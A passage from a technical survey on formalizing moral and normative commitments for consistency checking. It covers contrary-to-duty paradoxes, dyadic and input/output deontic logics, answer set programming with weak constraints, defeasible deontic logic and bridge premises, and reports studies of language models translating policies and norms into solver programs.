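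The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontic logic raises the objection by asking what these conditionals are for if we can never detach the duty from its condition. Many defenders allow factual detachment when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Doe's case shows why this restriction is tempting. He can still refrain from killing his mother, so it seems wrong to infer that he ought to kill her gently merely because he is going to kill her. A translator who adopts the restriction must add a premise about what is settled, which the original text seldom provides. Farjami and colleagues, who tested language models with two dyadic logics, give "conditional norm not detachable" as their example of the feedback a model receives when a proof in such a logic fails.

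Linguists object to O(*b*/*a*) for a different reason. They expect the meaning of "if *a*, ought *b*" to come from the separate meanings of "if" and "ought", but O(*b*/*a*) is a single unit. Angelika Kratzer's widely used theory avoids this problem because "if" restricts the worlds that "ought" applies to. In Chisholm's example, "if Jones doesn't go" removes the worlds where he goes, and what he ought to do is what he does in the best of the rest. The resulting inferences differ little from those of dyadic logic, so the choice between the two matters more for explaining English than for checking consistency.

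### Actual and ideal obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones accept that the Jones in the example is under both duties, and they use a different operator for each. Oᵢ*b* means that *b* is ideally obligatory, and Oₐ*b* means that it is actually obligatory. A conditional duty O(*b*/*a*) yields Oₐ*b* if, given what people have decided, *a* is fixed and *b* could still go either way. It yields Oᵢ*b* if *a* would be fixed whatever people decided, and *b* could go either way depending on their decisions.

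Suppose Jones has decided to stay home but has not yet contacted his neighbors. He has an ideal obligation both to go and to tell them, Oᵢ(*g*∧*t*), and an actual obligation not to tell them, Oₐ¬*t*. Because the operators differ, D produces no contradiction and the duties don't combine into O(*g*∧¬*t*).

Carmo and Jones also require that C2 and C3 have the same logical form, and that the form of each sentence not depend on the other sentences in the text. The second requirement is useful for machine translation, because a language model that translates one sentence at a time cannot use C1 to decide where to put O in C3.

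The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether Jones's actual or ideal obligations should guide him, since he cannot satisfy both. If the actual ones should, he escapes the duty to go just by deciding not to, even though he could still change his mind. If the ideal ones should, it is hard to see what the actual ones are for.

The axioms have caused trouble too. Carmo and Jones revised them repeatedly between 1997 and 2022, and Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derives an odd result from the latest version. A student can get the grades A, B, C, D or F:

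1. Given A or B, the grade ought to be A. Given C or D, it ought to be C.
2. Only the part of an obligation that is possible in the given situation matters. So given A or B, the grade ought to be "A or C", and the same holds given C or D.
3. What is obligatory in each of two situations is obligatory in their union. So given A, B, C or D, the grade ought to be A or C.
4. An obligation persists in any narrower situation where someone can still fulfill it. So given B, C or D, the grade ought to be A or C.
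5. A is no longer possible, so given B, C or D, the grade ought to be C.

But B is better than C. In this system, a teacher who accepts the two assumptions in step 1 and denies that the student ought to get a C has inconsistent commitments, even though these commitments don't conflict. With ranked worlds, the argument fails at step 4. "A or C" is obligatory in the wider situation only because A is the best grade, and once A is unavailable, the best grade is B.

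Kjos-Hanssen proves that in the strongest version of the 1997 system, the obligations can exclude at most one possible world. Jones can stay home in at least two ways, with or without telling his neighbors, so C1 is false in every model that includes both. This version therefore cannot represent the example the system was meant to handle. Kjos-Hanssen verified these results in the proof checker Lean. They count against particular axioms, not the distinction between actual and ideal obligations, but anyone who uses such a logic should know which version the prover contains.

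### Treating norms as rules

All these logics treat "Jones ought to go" as a statement that is true or false. Some philosophers think that norms are more like commands, which are neither true nor false. If so, it is unclear what it means for a set of norms to be satisfiable. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, avoids this problem by writing each norm as a pair (*a*, *b*), meaning "if *a*, then *b* is required". It takes the facts as input and outputs the obligations that result from the norms those facts trigger.

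Chisholm's norms are (⊤, *g*), (*g*, *t*) and (¬*g*, ¬*t*), and the fact is ¬*g*. In the simplest version, the output is *g* and ¬*t*, which is the pragmatic oddity again. If an output may trigger further norms, *g* also triggers *t*, so the output contains both *t* and ¬*t*. One solution is to discard obligations that conflict with the facts. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), which also works with rules, does this in its version of Chisholm's example, about a manager who ought to review a budget. For Jones, this removes *g* and leaves only ¬*t*, which is sensible advice for someone who is staying home.

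However, the duty Jones is violating has disappeared from the output, so a checker must find violations in some other way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection to logics that let an exception cancel a conclusion. Jones is breaking his duty to help, which has not been cancelled or outweighed. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* avoids Chisholm's paradox with norms that other rules can pre-empt, which raises the same question of whether a broken duty is being treated as a cancelled one.

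Input/output logic also makes some commitments hard to write down. Because the procedure produces obligations as outputs, it is unclear how to place one inside a longer sentence, such as "Ann believes that murder is wrong and sometimes happens" or "It is permissible that *p* is obligatory". The logic has its own accounts of permission, so it can express the dinner guest's claim that eating the roast is permissible. But a general translator would still need another logic for the rest of the text.

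None of these repairs is best for every purpose. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) uses Chisholm's paradox to lead students from standard to dyadic deontic logic within one proof assistant. Before anyone relies on a logic, it should pass two tests on Chisholm's four sentences. The sentences must be satisfiable together, and they must remain satisfiable when any one is replaced by its negation.

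### Low pressure in a dialysis machine

The problem also arises in systems that have no deontic operators. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into formulas for the solver Z3. Their system, VERIMED, flagged requirement r11 as redundant because of r55:

- r11: During initiation, if the venous pressure falls below the lower limit, the software must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm.
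- r55: The venous pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above the lower limit.

VERIMED encodes an unconditional requirement, such as r55, as true in every state of the machine. To test whether r11 is redundant, the solver looks for a state that satisfies all the other requirements but in which the pressure is too low and the machine does not respond. Because r55 excludes every state with low pressure, no such state exists, and r11 counts as redundant. In a second pair of the same form, one requirement requires the conductivity of the dialysis fluid to be between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm, and the other specifies what happens when it goes beyond the permissible limits.

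Hall and Eiers call redundancy "a review signal rather than a verdict". They advise engineers to check whether r55 excludes low pressure on purpose or whether one requirement is too strong. Another interpretation, which goes beyond theirs, is that r11 is a contrary-to-duty obligation and the encoding turned the duty in r55 into a fact. If the pressure ought to stay above the limit, r11 specifies what to do when it doesn't. This interpretation is more certain for conductivity, where the text uses "must", than for r55, which may describe how the machine sets its own limit.

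If the interpretation is right, deleting r11 would remove the alarm in the situation it was written for. The encoding would also affect questions about such situations. VERIMED accepts an answer if the requirements, the situation and the negation of the answer are inconsistent. A conductivity of 17 mS/cm already contradicts the requirements, so any answer about what the machine must do would pass this test.

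A translator can avoid this without a full deontic logic by adapting an idea of Alan Ross Anderson's. Anderson defined "*p* is obligatory" as "necessarily, if *p* is false, a norm has been violated". In this style, r55 becomes "if the pressure is less than 22.5 mmHg above the limit, then *s*", where *s* means that r55 has been violated. Low pressure is now possible, and r11 no longer follows. If the translator rewrites r11 in the same way, r11 needs its own violation atom. With a shared atom, low pressure would make *s* true whether or not the alarm sounds, and r11 would be redundant again.

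### How language models judge these inferences

A language model that translates norms also tends either to accept or to reject the inferences that cause the paradoxes. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2025) tested five models on short arguments about obligation and permission. The arguments did not include sets like Chisholm's but did include Ross's inference, such as "You must pay your taxes, so you must pay your taxes or evade them". The paper counted rejecting this inference as correct, in line with most people's intuitions, although it is valid in KD. The table gives the share of 40 such arguments that each model rejected.

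| Model | No examples in the prompt | One example per pattern | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 80.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.0% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Phi-4 | 67.5% | 82.5% | 75.0% |

The improvement in the middle column is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt included Ross's example about the letter with the expected answer. The results still show that whether a model reasons in line with closure can depend on the prompt. These models are several generations old by late 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

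GPT-4o's answers also depended on wording. Without examples, it accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" in only 56.7% of cases, but always accepted the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Ozeki and colleagues trace many of the errors to the phrase "can choose to", one of their ways of expressing permission. GPT-4o took "You can choose to take care of your health" to mean that doing so is optional. That is a natural reading, so the test may be partly at fault.

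GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini accepted every argument of the form "If Ann is a student, she must attend class; Ann is a student; so she must attend class". This inference, called factual detachment, is invalid in ranked-world logics, but the benchmark counts it as valid. It seems harmless for ordinary conditions like being a student. The results don't show whether the models would also infer that Doe ought to kill his mother gently.

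## Rules with exceptions: answer set programming and defeasible logic

Most people who say that lying is wrong would still lie to keep a surprise party secret or to save a life. The standard translation, ∀*x*(L*x*→W*x*), allows no exceptions. If *b* is a lie that saved someone's life, a speaker who accepts L*b* and ¬W*b* contradicts the principle, and every further exception adds another contradiction. The conflict is real for people who mean the principle strictly, but for everyone else it arises only because a rule of thumb was translated as a universal law.

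Laws have exceptions too. *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, 2022) gives the example of breaking a window of someone else's home, which is normally illegal, but not if it is the only way to reach an injured person and give first aid.

A translator could write the exceptions into the rule. With S*x* for "*x* saves a life", the principle becomes ∀*x*((L*x*∧¬S*x*)→W*x*). But the list of exceptions must be complete, because any missing exception produces a contradiction again. The solver also can't derive that an ordinary lie is wrong without the premise ¬S*x*, whereas people condemn a lie without first establishing that it saved no one. These problems arise because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In a nonmonotonic logic, a conclusion can hold by default and lapse when more information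 is added.

### Answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) is a nonmonotonic rule language with fast solvers. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009), in *Answer Set Programming*, introduce it through rules of the form

*a* ← *b*₁, …, *b*ₘ, not *c*₁, …, not *c*ₙ.

This means that *a* holds if all the *b*'s hold and the program gives no way to derive any of the *c*'s. The part before the arrow is the head and the part after it is the body. A rule without a body is a fact.

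In ASP, "not" expresses default negation, which treats a statement as false when nothing supports it. ASP also has strong negation, written −*p*, which holds only if the program derives that *p* is false. In John McCarthy's example of a railroad crossing, the rule "walk if not train" allows someone who hasn't looked to cross, while "walk if −train" allows them to cross only after establishing that no train is coming.

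Here is a six-line program about two lies, *a* and *b*. The variable X stands for either of them.

| Label | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | lie(*a*). | *a* is a lie. |
| R2 | lie(*b*). | *b* is a lie. |
| R3 | wrong(X) ← lie(X), not excused(X). | A lie is wrong unless something excuses it. |
| R4 | excused(X) ← saves_life(X). | Saving a life excuses a lie. |
| R5 | −wrong(X) ← excused(X). | An excused lie is not wrong. |
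| R6 | apologize(X) ← wrong(X). | Whoever told a wrong lie ought to apologize. |

An answer set is a set of statements that the rules can rebuild from nothing. To test a candidate set M:

1. Delete every rule whose body contains "not *c*" for some *c* in M.
2. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
3. Start from the facts and apply these rules until nothing new follows.
4. M is an answer set if the result is exactly M and does not contain both a statement and its strong negation.

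The candidate {lie(*a*), lie(*b*), wrong(*a*), wrong(*b*), apologize(*a*), apologize(*b*)} excuses neither lie, so step 1 deletes nothing and step 2 shortens R3 to wrong(X) ← lie(X). The two facts and the rules then imply that both lies are wrong and that both call for an apology. Together with the facts, these conclusions are exactly the candidate, so it is an answer set.

The candidate {lie(*a*), lie(*b*), wrong(*a*), apologize(*a*), excused(*b*), −wrong(*b*)} excuses *b*, so step 1 deletes R3 for *b*. But excused(*b*) could come only from saves_life(*b*), which no rule or fact provides. Step 3 therefore yields neither excused(*b*) nor −wrong(*b*), and the candidate fails. By contrast, a classical solver that reads the rules as ordinary conditionals accepts this candidate as a model, because R4 doesn't prevent a lie from being excused for some other reason. The solver therefore cannot derive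 that *b* is wrong.

Suppose we learn that *b* saved a life and add the fact saves_life(*b*). The only answer set is now {lie(*a*), lie(*b*), saves_life(*b*), excused(*b*), −wrong(*b*), wrong(*a*), apologize(*a*)}. The program no longer derives that *b* was wrong or that it requires an apology, but it still derives both for *a*.

A program may also contain hard constraints, which are rules with no head. For example, ← help, meet eliminates every answer set in which someone does both. A weak constraint only adds a penalty to the answer sets that violate it. *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019) gives each weak constraint a weight and a level. Solvers compare answer sets by the total weight of their violations at the highest level and use lower levels only to break ties, so no number of violations at a low level can outweigh one at a higher level.

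### When a program has no answer set

Suppose the speaker insists that *b* was not wrong but gives no excuse. We add −wrong(*b*) and leave out saves_life(*b*). R3 still yields wrong(*b*), so the program has no answer set because its rules support both wrong(*b*) and −wrong(*b*), which is close to a classical contradiction.

However, a program can have no answer set even when the same sentences are satisfiable in classical logic. The shortest example is *p* ← not *p*. If *p* is missing from the candidate set, the rule produces it. If *p* is in the set, step 1 deletes the rule and nothing supports *p*. But the classical formula ¬*p*→*p* means that *p* is true. Deriving both a statement and its strong negation also causes inconsistency, which Eiter and colleagues describe as "of a different quality".

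Ordinary moral claims can form such a loop. Suppose someone says that Ann is to blame unless Ben is, Ben is to blame unless Cem is, and Cem is to blame unless Ann is. The obvious rules are:

- blame(ann) ← not blame(ben).
- blame(ben) ← not blame(cem).
- blame(cem) ← not blame(ann).

If Ann is to blame, nothing supports blaming Cem, so Ben is to blame, and then nothing supports blaming Ann. If Ann is not to blame, then Cem is to blame, so Ben is not, and therefore Ann is. Each assumption leads to its opposite, so there is no answer set. But the speaker's claims are compatible, because they would all be true if any two of the three shared the blame. A checker that treated the missing answer set as a contradiction would report a false conflict.

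One safeguard is to run the same rules through a classical solver. In a program without strong negation, every answer set is also a classical model, so if the classical version is inconsistent, the program has no answer set. If the classical version is consistent but the program has no answer set, the cause is how the rules use defaults. Checking for an answer set before querying the program is also important, because under the ASP-Core-2 standard every query counts as true when no answer set exists.

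Using hard constraints for duties causes a different problem. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* translates "*p* is obligatory" as ← not *p*, which keeps only the worlds in which *p* holds. This works for describing worlds where people comply, but if the program also includes facts about what people actually did, a broken duty eliminates every answer set and looks like a contradiction.

### Ganascia on lying to a murderer

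Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant disagreed about whether you may lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, Ganascia (2007) wrote ASP programs for Kant's position, Constant's position and an Aristotelian one.

The Aristotelian program selects the least unjust action. Given only that lying and murder are both bad, half of its answer sets contain telling the truth and half contain lying. To exclude telling the truth, Ganascia had to add that a lie is better than a murder. He notes that nothing in the framework justifies this preference, so the programmer has to state it.

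The Kantian program allows me to adopt a maxim only if everyone can adopt it. Under its rules, nobody trusts a person whose maxim allows lying, and a constraint requires at least one person to be trustworthy. If everyone adopted such a maxim, the constraint would be violated, so the program requires telling the truth even to the murderer.

Constant held that we owe the truth only to people who deserve it. In the program for his view, a listener does not deserve the truth if the worst consequence of telling it is worse than lying, so every answer set contains the lie. Ganascia points out that this program doesn't explicitly rank lying above denouncing a friend. But the rule about who deserves the truth compares the murder with the lie, so the ranking is now part of the definition of "deserve".

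### Norms as weak constraints

The murderer case needs a ranking of two duties, and weak constraints provide a systematic way to write one. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, apply them to Plato's dilemma, in which a parent has agreed to meet a friend for dinner but must take a child to the hospital. Their program contains:

- a penalty at level 3 if there is an emergency and helping the child is not obligatory;
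- a penalty at level 2 if meeting the friend is not obligatory;
- a hard constraint against doing both.

A common set of rules, used for every example, also excludes answer sets in which something obligatory does not happen, so the two duties cannot appear together. In the best answer set, the parent has a duty to help the child, and the broken appointment appears only as a penalty of 1 at level 2. If both duties were at the same level, two answer sets would be equally good, one for each duty.

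A translator can assign the levels from the speaker's comparisons. Duties that outrank no others receive the lowest level. The translator sets these aside, gives the next level to duties that outrank none of those remaining, and repeats until every duty has a level. The procedure fails if the comparisons form a circle. Weights handle cases in which several small duties together matter as much as a large one.

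This method can add rankings that the speaker never made. Suppose the speaker ranks helping a child above keeping appointments and believes in repaying debts, but has never compared that duty with the other two. Since repaying debts outranks nothing, it gets the lowest level, and helping the child outranks it. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding makes all obligations comparable and that some normative systems may need solutions that are not comparable.

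They also separate exceptions from duties that apply after a violation. Suppose a cottage must not have a fence, any fence it does have must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. By the sea, neither the ban nor the color requirement applies. Elsewhere, a white fence is better than a brown one but still breaks the rule. A translator who treated white fences as an exception would lose the original duty not to have a fence.

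Hatschka and colleagues tested the method by using it to restrict a program that had learned to play the video game Pac-Man. A "vegan" Pac-Man was not supposed to eat any ghosts. Across 1,000 games, it ate an average of 0.031 ghosts per game, compared with 0.043 for an earlier version whose norms were written in defeasible deontic logic.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic gives priorities to rules instead of attaching penalties to outcomes. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, write "if you place an order, you ought to pay" as order ⇒ₒ pay. A rule with the opposite conclusion rebuts it, and a superiority relation lists which rules are stronger than which others. Deriving an obligation requires a rule for it whose conditions hold and, for every rebutting rule whose conditions also hold, a stronger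 rule supporting the obligation.

Permissions have their own arrow, ⇒ₚ. For example, Australian credit law forbids people to engage in credit activities without a license. The rules are:

- r₁: ⇒ₒ ¬credit_activity
- r₂: license ⇒ₚ credit_activity
- r₂ > r₁

Without a license, only r₁ applies and the activity is forbidden, but if there is a license, r₂ defeats r₁. The separate arrow matters because an exception to a prohibition is often only a permission. If a "U-turn permitted" sign were translated as a stronger obligation, every driver who saw it would be obliged to make a U-turn.

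Sometimes the priority follows from the rules themselves. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) lets one obligation override another if the two are incompatible given the known facts and the first has a strictly more specific condition. "If a lie would save a life, tell it" therefore overrides "don't lie". But specificity doesn't decide between "don't lie" and "don't betray a friend who is in hiding" if neither condition implies the other, so someone has to rank them.

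If nobody ranks two rules that impose conflicting duties, defeasible logic derives neither duty. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a park with one rule that forbids vehicles to enter and another that requires them to enter in an emergency. Without a ranking, an ambulance is neither forbidden nor obliged to enter. Both entering and staying out are then "weakly permitted", meaning that the rules don't establish a prohibition on either.

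The same happens with the dinner guest. If the promise to eat the roast and the duty not to cause animal suffering are written as two unranked rules, they block each other. Eating the roast is then weakly permitted, as the guest claimed, but only because of this conflict. In standard deontic logic, the same commitments are inconsistent.

### Compiling "unless" into classical logic

Some exceptions don't need a nonmonotonic logic. Philosophers, lawyers and other experts use a fixed pattern to write SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules for robots and other autonomous systems. In the standard example, a care robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. It should then keep them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

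Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate such rules into propositional logic. They write "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ→φ, and show that "unless" does not also mean that φ is false when ψ is true. Someone can say that Ana will be at the meeting unless she is in Rome, and then add without contradiction that she might join remotely from there. Likewise, "Lying is wrong unless it saves a life" leaves open whether a lie that saves a life is wrong. If the translation made φ false whenever ψ is true, a speaker who accepted this rule and condemned one such lie would seem inconsistent.

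Adding "in which case χ" gives (¬ψ→φ)∧(ψ→χ). Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. Let *o* be a duty to open the curtains, *n* a duty not to open them and *s* a duty to explain. The whole rule becomes:

(*a*∧*d*→*o*) ∧ (*a*∧¬*d*∧¬*h*→*n*∧*s*) ∧ (*a*∧¬*d*∧*h*→*o*)

No two of these conditionals apply in the same situation, so the exceptions cannot clash with the main rule. But if the robot knows that the user is undressed and doesn't know whether they are distressed, neither *o* nor *n* follows. Troquard and colleagues also give an ASP version, in which the robot assumes that a user is undressed and calm unless it has other information. Assuming that the user is undressed protects their privacy, but assuming that they are calm could lead the robot to refuse someone who urgently needs the curtains open.

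The classical version can also miss conflicts between separate rules. Suppose another rule forbids opening the curtains after dark, and a dressed user asks at night. Both *o* and *n* follow, but they are different atoms, so the solver returns "sat". The translator has to add ¬(*o*∧*n*), which applies axiom D of standard deontic logic to this action.

### Policy-as-logic: language models write the rules

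By 2026, language models could write entire ASP programs from policy documents. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, divide the work as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, translates the policy into an ASP program once. The prompt asks it to encode every rule, exception and edge case, and to use default negation where the policy implies a default.
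2. For each question, a smaller model extracts the relevant facts. It sees a list of the facts to look for but not the policy.
3. The ASP solver Clingo combines the facts with the program.
4. Ordinary code turns the answer set into a decision.

They tested this on airline baggage fees, income tax, basketball trades under the NBA's salary rules, and a workplace conduct policy. The table compares the method with putting the whole policy, without a worked example, in the smaller model's prompt. Of the four extraction models, the table shows only the largest and smallest.

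| Task | GPT-OSS-120B, policy in prompt | GPT-OSS-120B, with ASP | Granite-4.1 8B, policy in prompt | Granite-4.1 8B, with ASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 38% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| NBA trades | 25% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

The ASP version was also more stable when the researchers reworded the questions or added misleading context. On reworded airline questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 98% with ASP and 27% without it. With ASP, an airline question took about a tenth as many tokens because the prompt no longer included the policy. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than the small models tested here and may gain less from a solver.

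All four extraction models scored 31% on tax, and their scores also matched at each level of difficulty. They shared one ASP program, which probably limited their scores. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of the generated programs have gaps. An exception missing from a program would affect every question it applies to, however well the smaller model extracts the facts.

The workplace policy is the closest of the four to ordinary moral commitments, and ASP brought no consistent improvement on it. Its rules are simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs, but it is hard to judge whether a message describes a violation. For example, Granite-4.1 misread a reminder that vaping before meetings breaks the rules, and the system classified the reminder as unsafe. A solver cannot correct such a mistake, nor could it correct a wrong judgment about whether an act was cruel or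 a promise was sincere.

### Do exceptions hide real inconsistencies?

These methods avoid false conflicts by letting some rules give way to others. The obvious objection is that real conflicts can disappear in the same way. The usual ASP pattern for a default would replace R3 with

wrong(X) ← lie(X), not −wrong(X).

With this rule, a speaker can exempt any lie by denying that it was wrong, so someone who condemns lying but excuses every lie they have told would pass the consistency check. Weak constraints are just as permissive, because a program that has any answer set also has an optimal one. Norms written only as weak constraints can therefore never make a program inconsistent. In defeasible deontic logic, two unranked duties cancel each other, as they did for the dinner guest.

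A logic with exceptions doesn't have to be this tolerant. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013), more specific obligations override general ones, but if *p* and ¬*p* are both obligatory and nothing resolves the conflict, the obligations are inconsistent. The original R3 is also stricter than the usual pattern. It requires an excuse, so there is no answer set if a speaker denies that *b* was wrong without giving one.

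The more general reply is that exceptions and priorities are also commitments, and people can examine them like any others. An analyst can run the solver without them, list the clashes that appear, and ask the speaker about each exception or ranking that had removed a clash. With weak constraints, the penalties in the best answer set already show which duties it violates.

Priorities can also conflict. Suppose the dinner guest eats the roast because promises outrank animal suffering, but refuses foie gras at another dinner despite a similar promise. The two verdicts require opposite rankings of the same duties, so the priorities form a circle. The guest can resolve the conflict by distinguishing the cases, perhaps because foie gras involves worse suffering. That distinction becomes a new commitment, which the analyst can test on other meals.

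This reply works only if the priorities are the speaker's own. In the airline test, 94 of the 300 questions had two or three answer sets because the policy didn't settle which bag travels free. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the cheapest result. That is reasonable for baggage, but a similar instruction in a moral program would rank duties that the speaker had left unranked. As with added premises, the analyst should label each priority as stated by the speaker or supplied by the analyst.

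Even a speaker's own priorities can be arbitrary without being inconsistent. Someone could accept a separate exception for each of their lies, and the solver would find no inconsistency. It could list the exceptions, but a person would have to judge whether they have anything in common besides who told the lies.

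## Factual premises that connect commitments

The dinner guest's first two commitments share no atoms. A1, O¬(*s*∧*v*), forbids causing serious animal suffering (*s*) that is easily avoidable (*v*), while A2, P*e*, permits eating the roast (*e*). In propositional logic, two satisfiable formulas that share no atoms are satisfiable together, because choosing truth values that satisfy one doesn't restrict the atoms of the other. The same holds in standard deontic logic (KD), where pairing each world of one formula's model with each world of the other's gives a joint model. So no solver can find a conflict between A1 and A2 until someone adds the facts about the roast, *e*→*s* (F1) and *e*→*v* (F2).

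F1 and F2 are bridge premises. A speaker may never have thought of a bridge premise, whereas an arguer relies on the unstated premises of an argument. The guest may have adopted A1 after watching a documentary and A2 out of politeness, years apart, without considering where roasts come from.

### Inconsistent outright or given the facts

A set of commitments is inconsistent outright if it is unsatisfiable by itself. It is inconsistent given the facts if the commitments and the factual premises are each satisfiable on their own but not together. The factual premises must be checked separately because, if they contradict each other, they would make any set of commitments look inconsistent.

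Rules that conflict only because of the facts of a situation still pass Ruth Marcus's test for consistency. In *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, McConnell (1988) gives the example of someone whose promise to meet a student conflicts with a duty to help an accident victim.

Some bridges are conceptual instead of factual. Suppose a speaker says that killing an innocent person is always wrong and that some acts of euthanasia are not wrong. With K*x* for "*x* kills an innocent person", U*x* for "*x* is an act of euthanasia" and W*x* for "*x* is wrong", the formulas are ∀*x*(K*x*→W*x*) and ∃*x*(U*x*∧¬W*x*). They are satisfiable together, but adding ∀*x*(U*x*→K*x*), "euthanasia is killing an innocent person", makes them contradictory. If this premise is true, it is true because of what the words mean, and no change of circumstances would remove the conflict. F1, by contrast, would be false of a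 mushroom roast. An analyst who already runs the solver with and without the factual bridges can distinguish conceptual from factual conflicts by adding a run without the conceptual bridges.

The line between conceptual and factual bridges is not sharp, and people dispute conceptual bridges too. Someone may count switching off a ventilator as euthanasia but deny that it is killing. If they would permit euthanasia only in such cases, their two commitments are compatible.

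Other bridges contain a moral judgment. If "murder" means wrongful killing, "Abortion is murder" already implies that abortion is wrong, even though it looks like a definition. F2 is also partly a moral judgment, because whether suffering is "easily" avoidable depends on how much trouble people should take to avoid it. Two people who agree on every fact about farming could disagree about that. A premise like this belongs among the commitments, so it can count against the speaker only if they accept it.

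### Facts must also hold in the ideal worlds

The earlier derivation of the conflict in KD treated F1 and F2 as true in every world. As plain facts about the actual world, they produce no conflict. A model with two worlds makes everything true:

| World | *e* | *s* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | true | true | true |
| Ideal world (the only one, from the standpoint of both) | true | false | false |

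F1 and F2 are true in the actual world. A1 is true because nobody causes suffering in the ideal world, and A2 is true because the guest eats the roast there. Even A3, O*e*, is true. In the guest's ideal world, eating the roast harms no animal, and the formulas don't exclude such a world.

The bridges therefore need an operator □, where □φ means that φ is true in every world that is possible from the standpoint of the actual one. They also need the principle

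□φ → Oφ.

This sounds as if everything necessary were a duty, but it means only that the ideal worlds are among the possible ones. The derivation then runs as follows:

1. □(*e*→*s*) and □(*e*→*v*) (F1 and F2).
2. □(¬(*s*∧*v*)→¬*e*) (from 1).
3. O(¬(*s*∧*v*)→¬*e*) (from 2, by □φ→Oφ).
4. O¬(*s*∧*v*) (A1).
5. O¬*e* (from 3 and 4, by axiom K).

Line 5 contradicts A2. The ideal world in the table is no longer possible, because *e* is true and *s* is false there.

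In some systems, □φ→Oφ is a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontic logic describes one by Stig Kanger, which is closely related to Anderson's definition of obligation in terms of violated norms. Kanger uses an atom *d* for "all normative demands are met", defines O*p* as □(*d*→*p*), and assumes that *d* is possible. The theorem holds because whatever is true in every possible world is true in the worlds where *d* holds. Together with the □ forms of F1 and F2, A1 and A3 imply that *d* is impossible, which contradicts the assumption. "Unsat" here means that the guest cannot meet every demand in these circumstances.

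It is less clear which worlds should count as possible. Logical possibility is too broad, since a roast that harmed no animal involves no contradiction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral dilemmas, □ means physical necessity, but the laws of nature also allow a harmless roast. In the dinner example, □ has to cover whatever the guest can no longer change, such as which roast is on the table and how the farm treated the pig.

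This reading creates false conflicts if a translator applies □ to every such fact. Suppose the pig spent its life in a cage (*c*). Nobody at the table can change that, so □*c* holds, and □φ→Oφ gives O*c*: the pig ought to have lived in a cage. A guest who thinks it ought not to have (O¬*c*) is then inconsistent by axiom D. The Good Samaritan paradox also leads to the conclusion that something bad ought to have happened. Restricting □ to conditionals that connect an act with its consequences avoids this problem but raises another.

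### When a bridge depends on someone else's wrongdoing

Eating the roast causes suffering partly because of how farmers treat pigs. Suppose the guest also believes that the farm ought to be humane, O*f*, and that eating the roast would cause no serious suffering if it were. A more careful version of F1 is then □((*e*∧¬*f*)→*s*). We change F2 in the same way and add ¬*f* as a fact about the actual world. O¬*e* no longer follows. In the ideal worlds the farm is humane, so the guest can eat the roast without causing serious suffering, and A1 and A2 are both true.

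The solver returns "sat" and misses the conflict, although the guest is about to eat a roast from an inhumane farm. If the translator tries to fix this by writing □¬*f*, the result is O¬*f*, which contradicts O*f* and creates a false conflict.

The cause is the same as in Chisholm's example about Jones and his neighbors, except that here someone else has broken the duty. Dyadic deontic logic again solves the problem. A1 becomes O(¬(*s*∧*v*)/¬*f*), which means that, given that the farm is not humane, one ought not to cause serious and easily avoidable suffering. A2 becomes a permission to eat the roast given ¬*f*. In the best worlds with an inhumane farm, nobody causes such suffering, so the guest doesn't eat, and the conflict reappears. The translator has to write the condition into A1 because, in a logic of ranked worlds, an unconditional duty need not hold in worse circumstances.

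Many of the facts that connect everyday moral commitments depend on other people's wrongdoing. Buying a cheap shirt, for example, supports forced labor only if someone is forcing people to work. A translator who states such facts as necessary treats that wrongdoing as fixed. This may be reasonable when formalizing a shopper's commitments, but not the factory owner's.

### Asking a language model for the missing premises

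A language model can supply many of these connecting premises. In Logic-Explainer, an early example, Quan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo add premises whenever the system failed to prove that an act was wrong. The model also predicted in advance which of six kinds of norm the act violated: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty.

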